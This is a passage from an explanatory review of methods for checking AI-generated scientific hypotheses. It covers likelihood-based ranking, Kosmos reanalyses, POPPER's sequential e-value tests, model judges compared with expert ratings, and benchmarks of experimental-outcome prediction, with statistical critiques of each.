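$$\ell_t=-\log\frac{e^{z_t[x_t]}}{\sum_v e^{z_t[v]}}$$

This is low when the model expected the token. The second score, the raw energy, skips the conversion to probabilities:

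$$E_t=-z_t[x_t]$$

Both scores are averages over the tokens of the hypothesis, and lower is better. For a three-token hypothesis with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, the average negative log-likelihood is 1.39, the same as if every token had a probability of 0.25.

The two are closely related, since

$$E_t=\ell_t-\log\sum_v e^{z_t[v]}$$

Adding 5 to every logit at one position would lower the raw energy there by 5, but it wouldn't change the model's probabilities, so its output would stay the same. The standard training objective depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't constrain such shifts. That may be one reason the raw energy works well in some models and badly in others.

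The test set, ResearchBench, has 1,323 papers from 12 disciplines. Each paper comes with 16 candidate hypotheses, one of which the paper published. Seven open-weight models scored the candidates. For comparison, GPT-5 received all 16 in one prompt and had to list the five most plausible.

| Method | Published hypothesis ranked first | Published hypothesis in top five |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.25% | 31.3% |
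| GPT-5, prompted | 16.6% | 41.7% |
| Negative log-likelihood, seven models | 33.1% | 62.1% |
| Raw energy, seven models | 32.8% | 59.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, negative log-likelihood | 32.2% | 58.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, raw energy | 53.1% | 77.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, raw energy | 13.5% | 33.6% |

Taken together, the two confidence scores put the published hypothesis first in 33.0% of cases, about twice as often as GPT-5. The 53.1% for Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, is the best result from 14 combinations of model and score, and Rajwal and colleagues chose it after seeing the results. With 1,323 papers, luck probably explains little of its lead, but a laboratory with new hypotheses would not have known in advance to use that combination. The same kind of score in Gemma 2 2B barely beat chance at placing the published hypothesis in the top five.

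The comparison with GPT-5 is weaker than it looks. It covers one model and one prompt, and ranking 16 hypotheses at once is harder than comparing two at a time, as in a tournament. In earth science, GPT-5's top five included the published hypothesis only 18.5% of the time, well below the 31.3% expected from random picks, which suggests that something about the prompt or the alternatives misled it. Rajwal and colleagues also report that the published hypothesis beat only 37.4% of its competitors in GPT-5's rankings, against 69–74% for negative log-likelihood. For GPT-5, they count a published hypothesis outside the top five as having lost to all 15 others, including the ten that GPT-5 also left out. Splitting those ties evenly raises the 37.4% to about 57%.

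### Familiar, fluent or true

Models could produce these results by memorisation rather than scientific judgement, since a model trained on a paper can easily predict its hypothesis. ResearchBench uses papers from 2024 or later, and the two Llama models, which gave the strongest results, have training data that end in December 2023. Models with later training data tended to do worse, whereas memorisation should have helped them do better. Some of the papers may still have circulated as preprints before the Llama models' training data ended.

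Style is a bigger worry because experts wrote the published hypotheses, which Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge may read better than the alternatives. Averaging negative log-likelihood over tokens makes the score sensitive to style. In a hypothesis of 60 tokens, naming the wrong drug might add 3 to the negative log-likelihood of one token, which raises the average by 0.05. Slightly awkward phrasing that adds 0.1 to every token raises the average by twice as much. All seven models ranked the published hypothesis first by negative log-likelihood for 12.6% of the papers, far more than independent guesses would produce, so they share some signal, which could be scientific plausibility or good prose.

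This benchmark also treats the published hypothesis as the correct one. Nobody showed in a laboratory that the other 15 candidates were false, and the published one could be false too. The scores therefore measure whether a hypothesis resembles the one that scientists published. This helps filter out garbled or irrelevant proposals, but it penalizes surprising ones. The heartburn tablet's unknown effect on mucus would score poorly because the model had no text to predict it from.

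### Testing a hypothesis on existing data

Data from earlier experiments can contradict a hypothesis in a way that a literature summary or a model's expectations cannot. Kosmos, a system from Edison Scientific, is built around such data. A scientist supplies a dataset and a research goal, and Kosmos spends up to 12 hours running analyses, searching the literature and proposing further hypotheses. Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) report in *Kosmos* that an average run executes 42,000 lines of code and reads 1,500 papers.

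To check the results, the team asked scientists to mark 102 statements from three reports as supported or refuted. The scientists did not see Kosmos's code or citations and had to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They marked 79.4% as supported, but the rate depended heavily on the kind of statement. Mitchener and colleagues give only percentages for the three kinds, and the counts below are the only ones that fit those percentages.

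| Kind of statement | Supported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 47 of 55 | 85.5% |
| Literature | 23 of 28 | 82.1% |
| Interpretation | 11 of 19 | 57.9% |
| All | 81 of 102 | 79.4% |

The interpretations are the statements most like a hypothesis, because they combine data and literature into an explanation, and they held up least often. With only 19 statements, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 77%, and that range leaves out the added uncertainty from having only three reports. Mitchener and colleagues suggest that Kosmos tends to treat statistically significant results as if they were scientifically valuable. They also found that it makes claims that are too strong.

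Reanalysis can support a hypothesis without testing its full mechanism, as one of Kosmos's discoveries shows. In data from ageing mice, Kosmos found that neurons in a vulnerable part of the brain had reduced activity in the genes for flippases, enzymes that keep a certain fat molecule on the inside of the cell membrane. When that molecule reaches the outside, it marks the cell for removal, so Kosmos proposed that the brain's immune cells clear these neurons away. The team had an analysis agent repeat the test five times on the same data. All five runs agreed, but this only checks the computation. The team then found the same pattern, though weaker, in mouse data from another research group. That is much better evidence, because chance features of the first dataset should not recur in the second. But all these datasets measured gene activity, so an experiment would still have to test whether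 the molecule moves to the outside of the neurons and whether immune cells remove them.

### Random genes as a baseline

A large dataset contains many correlations, so a chosen gene's correlation with something may mean little. A null model shows what chance or some broad pattern in the data would produce. Researchers keep the dataset and the analysis the same, replace the chosen genes with random ones thousands of times, and count how often the random genes do at least as well. *When AI Does Science*, by Humza Nusrat and Omar Nusrat, applies this method to three Kosmos hypotheses about radiation, one of which names two separate genes.

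| Kosmos's claim | Data | Correlation or accuracy | Random genes that did as well | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cells with more active DNA-damage genes respond more strongly through p53, a tumour-suppressing protein | 4 cell lines | rank correlation −0.40 | 75.6% | Refuted |
| The gene OGT predicts how far radiation turns certain genes down | 16 breast cancer cell lines | correlation 0.23 | 34.1% | Not significant |
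| The gene CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns certain genes up | 16 breast cancer cell lines | correlation 0.70 | 0.39% | Supported |
| The activity of 12 genes predicts the return of prostate cancer after treatment | 248 patients | concordance 0.613 | 1.7% | Uncertain |

The audit sums this up as one well-supported discovery, one uncertain result and one false result, a count that leaves out OGT.

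"Refuted" is too strong for Kosmos's first claim, because the data didn't support it but were too few to rule it out. Four cell lines can be ranked in only 24 ways, and 2 of those, or 8%, give a perfect correlation in one direction or the other. The test could therefore never have reached the usual 5% threshold. A correlation at least as strong as 0.40, in either direction, arises in 18 of the 24 rankings, or 75%. The 10,000 random gene sets gave 75.6%, so they added almost nothing to what the sample size already implied.

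The null model is more useful for the prostate cancer signature. By the conventional test, the signature's link to relapse had a p-value of 0.007. A hazard ratio measures how much the risk rises with the score, and 37% of random 12-gene signatures had one at least as far from no effect. Random signatures can predict relapse because many genes are more active in fast-growing tumours. Concordance is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher risk score relapses first, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Only 1.7% of random signatures matched Kosmos's on this measure. The two measures may disagree partly because a hazard ratio, unlike concordance, describes the change in risk per unit of score, so a signature that varies little between patients can have a large ratio without separating them well.

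CDO1 passed the audit, but whether it deserved to depends on how Kosmos found it. Only 39 of 10,000 random genes matched its result, which would be impressive if Kosmos had picked the gene from the literature in advance. The result would be unremarkable if Kosmos had searched the dataset for genes with high correlations, because a search through about 180 random genes has an even chance of finding one as good. A fair null model for a search would repeat the whole search on shuffled data and record the best gene each time. The audit also used the same data as Kosmos, a limitation noted in the paper that data from other cell lines would avoid.

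### Sequential tests with a limit on false positives

An AI agent that can keep trying analyses will eventually find one that appears to support almost any hypothesis. *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) introduces POPPER, a system that allows repeated tests while limiting the chance of a false positive. It is named after the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists should test hypotheses by trying to refute them.

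POPPER starts from the null hypothesis that the proposed effect doesn't exist and looks for something that should then be true of the data. If a gene has nothing to do with a disease, for example, its activity should not differ between the cell types that the disease affects and other cells. One agent designs this test after seeing only the names and descriptions of the columns in the dataset. A model judge checks that the test is relevant, and a second agent writes and runs the code. The result is a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true. POPPER converts each p-value into an e-value:

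$$e_i=\kappa\,p_i^{\kappa-1},\qquad 0<\kappa<1$$

It multiplies the e-values as it goes and accepts the hypothesis if the product reaches $1/\alpha$, which is 10 for a 10% limit on false positives.

The limit holds because e-values behave like winnings in a fair game. If the null hypothesis is true, p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the average e-value is

$$\int_0^1 \kappa\,p^{\kappa-1}\,dp=1$$

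Each new test then multiplies the running product by a number that averages 1, whatever the earlier results were. The product starts at 1, so its average stays at 1. Because it can't go below zero, it can reach 10 at most 10% of the time, since reaching 10 more often would push the average above 1. This holds even if POPPER stops as soon as the product reaches the threshold.

In a published example, POPPER tests whether the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, a signalling molecule of the immune system. The numbers fit a $\kappa$ of one half. The first test looked for physical contact between the relevant proteins and gave a p-value of 1, so the product fell to 0.5. The second found that ZAP70 and genes in the interleukin-2 pathway were active in the same tissues, with a p-value of 0.0088, which raised the product to 2.67. The example lists no p-value for the third test, but the final product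 fits only if that p-value was treated as 1, which would have halved the product to about 1.33. The fourth test linked rare variants of ZAP70 to immune traits with a p-value of 0.00047, which raised the product to 30.78, well above the threshold.

The mathematics holds only if the null hypothesis of every test is true whenever the main null hypothesis is true. The second ZAP70 test probably breaks this rule. ZAP70 is active in T cells, which also produce interleukin-2, so both would be more active in tissues with many T cells even if ZAP70 had no effect on interleukin-2. The relevance check is meant to catch such tests, but a model does the checking. In a sample of 90 proposed tests, the model passed 85% and human raters passed 77%.

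Huang and colleagues measured false positives by shuffling the columns of their datasets so that the null hypothesis was true. With a 10% limit on false positives, POPPER accepted between 8% and 10% of the hypotheses it tested on shuffled data, and between 58% and 64% of the true ones. Without the relevance check, its false positive rate rose to as much as 34%. Changing the model had a larger effect. When Claude Haiku 3.5 replaced Claude Sonnet 3.5, the model used for the main results, POPPER accepted 78% of the interleukin-2 hypotheses it tested on shuffled data.

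Some of the true hypotheses came from a laboratory screen that switched off genes across the genome, which ties this test more closely to experimental results than the other tests in this section. The false hypotheses did not come from the screen, and shuffling should also remove misleading links such as the one through T cells, so the measured error rate doesn't show how often POPPER would accept a gene that had failed in the laboratory.

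The 10% limit also applies to each hypothesis separately. If three of the laboratory's 30 drugs worked and it ran all 30 through POPPER, about 2.7 of the 27 useless drugs would pass, along with about 1.8 of the three good ones at a detection rate of 60%. Roughly 40% of the accepted drugs would work, four times the base rate, provided the existing data are relevant to the effect the laboratory cares about. Huang and colleagues leave to future work the problem of controlling the share of accepted hypotheses that are false. POPPER would not help with hypothesis B unless some dataset recorded both who took the heartburn tablet and how long they coughed.

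## How far automated scores agree with expert judgement

Without an experiment or a suitable dataset, a laboratory can still check whether an interim score agrees with expert judgement. Experts can rate a hypothesis in minutes, and most laboratories would consult them before paying for a test anyway. The Co-Scientist team began with an even easier check, using questions that already had answers.

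### Ratings against known answers

GPQA is a set of difficult multiple-choice questions written by experts in biology, physics and chemistry. Google's team gave Co-Scientist each question from the hardest part, the diamond set, as a research goal. The system produced answers and gave them Elo ratings through a tournament. The team grouped the answers to all the questions into bands 50 Elo points wide, and higher bands tended to have a larger share of correct answers. The top-rated answer was correct for 78.4% of the questions.

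Each band mixes answers from separate tournaments, whose ratings have no common zero point, so a band might look accurate only because it contains answers to easy questions. To account for this, the team measured each question's difficulty by how often Gemini 2.0, without the rest of the system, answered it correctly in 32 attempts. The 78.4% should instead be compared with the score from picking answers at random. If three-quarters of the answers to every question were correct, random picking would score 75%, and the tournament would have added only 3.4 points.

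Even a strong result on GPQA would be weak evidence about open hypotheses, because the judge may be able to work out the answers and so identify which of two responses is correct. A tournament rating converges to quality plus bias. A bias toward established science mostly favours the correct answer on exam questions, but on a new question it can favour a wrong one, such as hypothesis A, the familiar antiviral that doesn't work. Every GPQA question also has a correct option, whereas a list of 30 hypotheses may contain no true ones.

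### Expert ratings on 11 research goals

In the second check, reported in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026), seven expert biomedical researchers wrote 15 difficult research goals. For 11 of these goals, they ranked outputs from Co-Scientist, two Gemini models and OpenAI's o1 without knowing which system had produced each one. Co-Scientist came first, with an average rank of 2.36, where 1 is best and 4 is worst. It also had the highest ratings for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

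Co-Scientist's average rank of 2.36 is close to the 2.5 expected if experts had ranked the four outputs at random. Its ranks over 11 goals added up to 26, against 27.5 expected by chance. If the ranking had been random, the best-ranked of the four systems would typically have averaged about 2.1, which is better than Co-Scientist did. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

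Four language models also ranked the outputs for all 15 goals, and all four put Co-Scientist first. Two of them were Gemini models, and Co-Scientist is also built on Gemini, so their agreement may partly reflect shared preferences.

In a larger exercise, six cancer specialists gave high marks to 78 of Co-Scientist's drug-repurposing proposals. But another oncologist had already removed implausible proposals, so the marks don't show how good the system's unscreened proposals were.

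### Ratings from thousands of scientists

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger test in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*. The "probability" criterion that favours intuitive hypotheses comes from an earlier version of their paper, *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*.

The team started from 121,640 recent preprints, 88% of them in biology and medicine. OpenAI's o3-mini extracted the scientific puzzle and background facts from each, and a filter discarded any text that too closely resembled the preprint's hypothesis. In one example, the puzzle was why small loans to groups are repaid more often than similar loans to individuals, and the preprint's hypothesis was that group members put pressure on each other. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses from the puzzle and background alone.

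The team sent each paper's author five hypotheses that differed as much as possible. Authors rated each one from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and how willing they were to adopt it. Of 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 (6%) took part, and 5,259 of them supplied the 25,139 complete sets of ratings. Respondents resembled non-respondents in age, publications, citations and previous use of AI, though people curious about AI hypotheses may still have been more likely to reply.

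Three model judges rated the same hypotheses with the same instructions: Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and o4-mini Deep Research, which can search the web. No judge's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the scientists' scores on any quality. The Deep Research model came closest. Telling a judge about the scientist's own ideas helped in most cases, but it made the Deep Research model worse at judging novelty.

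A correlation of 0.35 would modestly help the laboratory with 30 drugs. The experts' five favourite drugs would average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean in the experts' own ratings, while five drugs chosen by the judge would average only about 0.5 above it.

The judges also gave most hypotheses similar scores, in the upper middle of the nine-point scale. Scientists used the extremes far more often. When Bao and colleagues explicitly encouraged the judges to give extreme scores, the standard deviation rose by only 0.33 points.

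Some of the disagreement must come from the scientists, because nearly every hypothesis had just one human rater, whose rating includes personal taste and chance. If the ratings of two equally qualified experts had a correlation of 0.36, a judge that matched their shared opinion perfectly would have a correlation of only 0.6 (the square root of 0.36) with either expert. A measured correlation of 0.35 would then mean that the judge's correlation with the shared opinion was 0.58. The real figure could be higher or lower, because the survey had no second ratings from which to estimate it.

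### Choosing the better of two

Tournaments depend on a judge choosing between two hypotheses at a time. Bao and colleagues tested such choices on 5,000 pairs in which the same scientist had given the two hypotheses different ratings. In one version, the judge rated each hypothesis separately and the higher score won, and in the other it compared the two directly. The last two rows of the table show models that the team trained on the scientists' ratings, each tested on pairs from its own field.

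| Judge | Method | Novelty | Feasibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Separate scores | 30% | 36% | 43% |
| | Direct choice | 53% | 58% | 60% |
| DeepSeek R1 | Separate scores | 41% | 40% | 48% |
| | Direct choice | 55% | 56% | 60% |
| o4-mini Deep Research | Separate scores | 43% | 41% | 55% |
| | Direct choice | 61% | 59% | 61% |
| Trained biology model | Separate scores | 69% | 62% | 67% |
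| Trained social-science model | Separate scores | 64% | 62% | 67% |

Ties probably explain why Gemini's score of 30% on novelty is lower than guessing would give. Judges often gave both hypotheses the same score, and a tie can't match a scientist who preferred one of them. If Gemini tied on 45% of the pairs and was right on 55% of the rest, its accuracy would be about 30%. Its novelty scores would then be slightly better than chance when they differed, but they differed too rarely to be useful.

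Choosing directly between two hypotheses removes the ties, which supports using tournaments. But the choices changed when the team swapped the order of the hypotheses or replaced "Is A better than B?" with the equivalent "Is B worse than A?" Running each match in both orders would deal with the effect of order but not the effect of wording.

Simpler measures of novelty did no better. One was perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. Four models ranked the hypotheses similarly by perplexity, but their average scores had little or no correlation with the scientists' ratings of novelty.

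### Training a judge on the ratings

The trained models in the table are reward models, built by adjusting the open-weight model Qwen3-14B to reproduce the scientists' preferences. For each pair and each quality, training reduces the loss

$$-\log\sigma(\Delta-\lambda m)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the reward of the hypothesis the scientist preferred minus the reward of the other, $m$ is the gap between the scientist's two ratings, and $\lambda$ controls how much that gap matters. The function $\sigma$ is the same as in the Bradley-Terry model. If $\lambda$ is 1, the loss is small only when the reward gap is well above 5 for a pair rated 8 and 3, or well above 1 for a pair rated 6 and 5. The model therefore learns both which hypothesis a scientist preferred and how strongly.

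The biology model agreed with scientists on 62% to 69% of pairs, depending on the quality being judged. Bao and colleagues compare this with 61% agreement between human reviewers, but that figure comes from different material, 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences, most of them in computing. To calculate it, they took pairs of papers with different scores from one reviewer position and checked how often the scores from another position favoured the same paper.

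The reviewer in a given position was usually a different person for each paper, so a paper could win because its reviewer was more generous. This lowers the measured agreement. The survey avoided this noise because the same scientist rated both hypotheses. Bao and colleagues therefore call the 61% a floor that a reliable model should exceed. Exceeding it doesn't show that their model agrees with a scientist better than a colleague would.

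The model also had the scientist's own ideas about the puzzle in its prompt, so it could have predicted some ratings by measuring how closely a hypothesis resembled them. A laboratory looking for drugs against a new disease has no published answer of its own to put in the prompt. The team also used test accuracy to compare candidate base models, which may make the reported figures slightly too high.

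The number of ratings was another constraint. Field-specific models worked best in biology and social science, which had the most ratings. In chemistry, the field-specific model scored 48% on feasibility, while a general model trained on all fields scored 59%.

### Ideas like their own

A reward model trained on scientists' ratings will also learn their biases. Scientists preferred hypotheses that resembled their own. Bao and colleagues measured resemblance by the similarity of the two texts, on a scale where 1 means that they have the same meaning. When a hypothesis was 0.1 closer to the scientist's own, its ratings changed as follows:

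- Probability rose by 0.34 points.
- Feasibility rose by 0.23 points.
- Novelty fell by 0.32 points.
- Willingness to adopt rose by 0.13 points, even after allowing for the other three ratings.

Some of this may be sound judgement. The authors had studied the puzzle and often knew what their data showed, so a hypothesis close to theirs may have been more likely to be true. The effect on adoption is harder to defend, because it remains after controlling for the ratings for truth, feasibility and novelty.

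Scientists were also cautious about which ideas they would adopt. One extra point for probability raised willingness to adopt by 0.31 points, compared with 0.13 for feasibility and 0.12 for novelty. Highly cited scientists were less willing to adopt AI ideas, although they rated the ideas' quality much as others did. A reward model trained on willingness to adopt would therefore reflect who answered the survey as well as how good the hypotheses were.

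All 26 models proposed null hypotheses, which claim that something has no effect or no relationship, less often than the human authors, who also rarely proposed them. In the running example, 27 of the 30 drugs don't work, so "this drug has no effect on the virus in airway cells" would be true of most of them. If a system proposes only positive effects, such claims never enter the tournament and no judge can reward them, including those that could save another laboratory a wasted experiment.

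### Four judges and 70 proposals

A model judge can give proposals scores close to an expert panel's and still rank them poorly. In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) collected 70 one-page proposals, a first version and a revision from each of 35 student teams, on 20 research questions in machine learning and language processing. Human reviewers and four model judges scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and ranked those that addressed the same question.

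| Evaluator | Average distance from panel's score | Correlation with order of panel's scores | Chose panel's top proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual human reviewer | 0.57 | 0.58 | 70% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.88 | 0.46 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.74 | 0.39 | 50% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.58 | 0.28 | 30% |

GPT-4.1's scores were closer to the panel's average than a typical reviewer's were, but it was worse at ranking the proposals. Qwen's scores were about as close as a reviewer's, yet it picked the best proposal no more often than chance, about one in three with so few proposals per question. A judge can score close to the panel but rank poorly if it gives every proposal an ordinary score, since most proposals are ordinary. Claude had the opposite problem, scoring proposals 0.83 points too low on average, which doesn't matter when a laboratory only needs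 a ranking.

The human row overstates how well the reviewers agreed, because Chen and colleagues compared each reviewer with an average that included that reviewer's own score. If three people scored at random, each person's scores would still have a correlation of about 0.58 with the panel's average. The real reviewers weren't necessarily guessing, but a fair comparison would leave each reviewer's own score out of the average.

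GPT-4.1 also gave higher scores to proposals that student teams had written with AI assistance, averaging 3.90 compared with 3.76 for those written without it. The human panel gave both groups an average of 3.61. Such a preference could distort tournaments between AI and human hypotheses, including the one in which Co-Scientist's ideas overtook the experts' best guesses.

There is only tentative evidence that GPT-4.1's preference between the two kinds of proposal differed from the panel's. Only one of the 20 questions had proposals of both kinds, so GPT-4.1 may have been favouring certain topics rather than a kind of proposal. The difference had a p-value of 0.059, just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and the test counted two versions from the same team as independent proposals.

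### How much agreement Robin's judge could reach

The prompt for Robin's judge was based on experts' choices, so a fair test of the judge's agreement with experts needs new pairs, preferably with new experts.

The experts' inconsistency also limits the result. With the earlier estimates of how often each side gives its usual answer, 94% for the judge and 73% for an expert, one choice by the judge would match one choice by an expert in only about 70% of cases, even if their usual answers matched on every pair:

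$$0.94\times0.73+0.06\times0.27\approx0.70$$

Agreement of 65% would therefore be three-quarters of the way from chance to the highest possible value. Asking an expert about each pair five times and taking the majority answer would raise that maximum to about 83%, provided the expert didn't just remember the earlier answers.

### When the experts are wrong

All the expert comparisons in this section measure agreement with expert opinion. The scientists in the survey by Bao and colleagues rated how likely each hypothesis was to be true, but nobody tested the hypotheses experimentally. An automated judge that matched the scientists perfectly would also reproduce any mistakes in their ratings.

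Imperfect agreement is even less informative. Let $r_{JE}$ be the correlation between judge and experts, and $r_{ET}$ the correlation between experts and the later experimental results. The judge's own predictive validity must lie within the range

$$r_{JE}\,r_{ET}\pm\sqrt{(1-r_{JE}^2)(1-r_{ET}^2)}$$

Suppose experts' scores have a correlation of 0.3 with experimental outcomes. An automated judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.35 with the experts' scores could then have a correlation with outcomes anywhere from −0.79 to almost 1. If the judge's correlation with the experts is 0.9, the range narrows to between −0.15 and 0.69, and if they agree perfectly, the judge's correlation with outcomes is also 0.3. Training a judge to agree with experts therefore makes its correlation with outcomes more predictable, but raises it only if the judge was previously worse than the experts.

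A reward model trained on the judgements of thousands of scientists has an advantage over any single scientist because individual mistakes tend to cancel out. But if most virologists wrongly expect hypothesis A's antiviral to work, the model will learn to give that hypothesis a high score.

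## How well models and reviewers predict experimental results

The most direct way to check an interim score is to compare it with the result of an experiment. Researchers can do this quickly by asking models or experts to predict the hidden results of finished experiments. They can also collect predictions before running the experiments, which takes longer but ensures that no forecaster has already seen the results.

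### Experiments in biology, physics and chemistry

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, built 405 tasks from finished experiments, reported in papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025. Half the tasks are in biology, and a quarter each are in physics and chemistry. Each task describes an experiment and its measurements, then asks for the outcome. In one, rats with a damaged Achilles tendon receive either a gel or the same gel containing a peptide, and the forecaster must predict the difference in a tissue-damage score between the two groups after eight weeks. Any answer from 4 to 6 points is counted as correct.

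About 28% of the tasks require a number like this. Another 40% are multiple choice with three or four options, and the remaining 32% require a written answer, which a model grades against an expert's checklist. Fifteen models did the tasks with web search turned off, and human experts did them too. The table shows the share of correct answers for the experts and the best-scoring model from each of three companies.

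| Forecaster | Biology | Physics | Chemistry | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 23% | 26% | 9% | 20% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 24% | 26% | 26% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25% | 26% | 16% | 23% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 22% | 19% | 21% |

Guessing would account for a large part of these scores. If each multiple-choice question has one correct option, random guesses would be right 25–33% of the time, which alone would give a score of 10–13% on the whole benchmark. The weakest of the 15 models scored about 14%. When Sehwag and colleagues asked the same questions without the options, accuracy fell for nearly every model.

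The human figure is also uncertain because some experts worked outside their speciality. The list matching experts to tasks includes zoology among the specialities for optics and particle physics. The model scores are dated, since all three companies have released newer models. For the laboratory with 30 drugs, a bigger limitation is that only 13 tasks come from pharmacology or toxicology.

### Knowing which predictions to trust

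A forecaster that is right one time in five would still be useful if it could tell which of its predictions were right. Sehwag and colleagues therefore asked models and experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each outcome without running the experiment. Experts were right about 5% of the time on the outcomes they rated least feasible to predict and about 80% on those they rated most feasible. Because the experts' overall accuracy was no higher than 20%, they can have rated at most about a fifth of the outcomes most feasible.

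The models' feasibility ratings barely predicted their accuracy, which stayed near 20% whether they rated a task feasible or not. Their stated confidence was no more informative. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence averaged 4.4 out of 5, and Qwen 3 235B's averaged 4.7, though Qwen answered only 17% of the tasks correctly.

The models were right more often about results that the experts had rated as more feasible to predict. This suggests an easy addition to a model's ranking of 30 drugs. Scientists could mark the drugs whose results they think anyone could predict, and the laboratory could give the model's scores more weight for those drugs.

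However, the tasks rated most feasible may be the least like new hypotheses. In one published example, an expert rated a task very feasible and correctly predicted a value of 0.4 for a measurement on colliding gold nuclei. The expert based the prediction on an earlier run of the same detector, which had found about 0.4. A laboratory testing an old drug on a new virus rarely has such a close precedent.

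Background notes written by experts raised the models' accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average, but notes the models wrote themselves usually lowered it. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 20% without notes, 21% with the experts' notes and 15% with its own. Robin's judge also relies on background reports written by a model, although that model searches the literature first.

### Choosing the real abstract

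Models looked like much better forecasters on an earlier benchmark, BrainBench, which Luo and colleagues published in 2024. Researchers copied abstracts of recent neuroscience papers and changed the main result in each copy. Forecasters had to pick the real abstract from each pair. Models averaged 81% accuracy and human experts 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

Luo and colleagues measured how well each model predicted the text of the two versions and counted the more predictable one as its choice, rather than having it answer in words. The ranking of published hypotheses by likelihood used a similar method. The models were right more often when the gap in predictability was large, so the gap also served as a measure of confidence. It may be more informative than the confidence ratings that SciPredict's models gave when asked.

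Later experiments by the same group suggest that the task requires little scientific reasoning. A model with only 124 million parameters, trained from scratch on neuroscience papers, matched the human experts. Models trained on papers with the characters reversed did about as well as models trained on normal text. Both results fit the view that BrainBench mostly measures knowledge of patterns in the literature. These patterns help to predict results, but they help least when the results are surprising.

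Researchers also write the real abstract's background and methods after they know the result, so those sentences tend to lead up to it, which gives the real abstract an advantage that no untested hypothesis has. Models did much worse on BrainBench when they saw only the sentences that differed between the real and altered abstracts.

### Leakage from the training data

If a model's training data contain the answers to a test, a problem called leakage, the model can score well by remembering results it could not have predicted. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments from well-known economics papers, which a language model has probably read or seen discussed. If each question had two possible answers, a model that remembered 56% of the results and guessed the rest at random would also score 78%.

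Models can't have memorized unpublished results, so these results make a better test of prediction. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025), a review, describes a study in which GPT-4 predicted the direction and relative strength of effects in many social science experiments, some of them unpublished, and was in many cases more reliable than human experts. But the experiments tested how people respond to messages or treatments, and language models learn from far more text about how people behave than about how a particular drug behaves in airway cells.

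A date cutoff like SciPredict's is the usual alternative, but it only works for models trained before that date. One of the benchmark's physics papers dates from May 2025, so training data collected that summer could include it. Sehwag and colleagues have also released the questions and answers, which may end up in future models' training data.

In *Variable names provide priors* (2026), five language models predicted numerical values in six datasets released after February 2026. With 100 examples from each dataset, the models had R² values of 0.76 to 0.90, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. The three best conventional machine-learning methods had values of 0.83 to 0.85. The models can't have memorised these datasets, although three of the six record the use of bicycle-hire and bus services that have published similar data for years. The harder problem for the laboratory is that the models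 were given 100 examples, and it has no results for its new disease when it chooses the first five drugs.

### Machine-learning experiments

The test most like ranking 30 hypotheses comes from machine learning, where experiments take minutes. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had three models propose changes to programs for eight old machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle, then write and run the new code. Five models predicted the new scores from the old program, its score, the proposed idea and the code change. Of 288 ideas, 269 gave usable results.

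Bansal and colleagues give R² as the share of variance explained, so its square root is the correlation between prediction and result, also called predictive validity.

| Model | R² | Correlation | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 0.64 | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 0.62 | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 0.42 | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 69% |

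A score that had a correlation of 0.70 with drug results would be valuable to the laboratory. The five highest-scoring candidates out of 30 would average about 1.0 standard deviation above the mean in the experiment, compared with 1.4 if the score predicted the results perfectly.

The correlation is partly a product of the study's design. To get a wide spread of results, Bansal and colleagues asked for half the ideas to improve the program and the other half to be plausible but make it worse. Knowing which instruction produced an idea would have been enough to predict the direction of its effect roughly 74% of the time, though the models making the predictions didn't see the instruction. A research assistant that is trying to help proposes only changes meant to improve the program, which leaves less variation to predict.

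Some of the success may also come from leakage, since the contests are old and people have discussed their solutions in public. In one contest, programs predict which online requests for a free pizza will succeed. Adding a column that records whether the giver's username is known raised the score by 2.75 standard deviations. Opus 5.5 predicted a rise of 2.96, while Kimi K3 predicted a fall. Opus may have worked out that a known giver implies a successful request, or it may have read about the trick. Results also varied widely by contest, with GPT-6 Astra's R² at 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another.

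Bansal and colleagues conclude that all five models underestimate large changes. They fitted a line that gives the average prediction for each real change. For Opus 5.5, its slope is 0.61, so a real change of 2 standard deviations goes with a predicted change of only about 1.2. But somebody deciding whether to run an experiment knows the prediction and wants the likely result, which calls for the line fitted the other way round. The product of the two slopes always equals R², so the second slope is

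$$\frac{R^2}{\text{first slope}}=\frac{0.49}{0.61}\approx0.80$$

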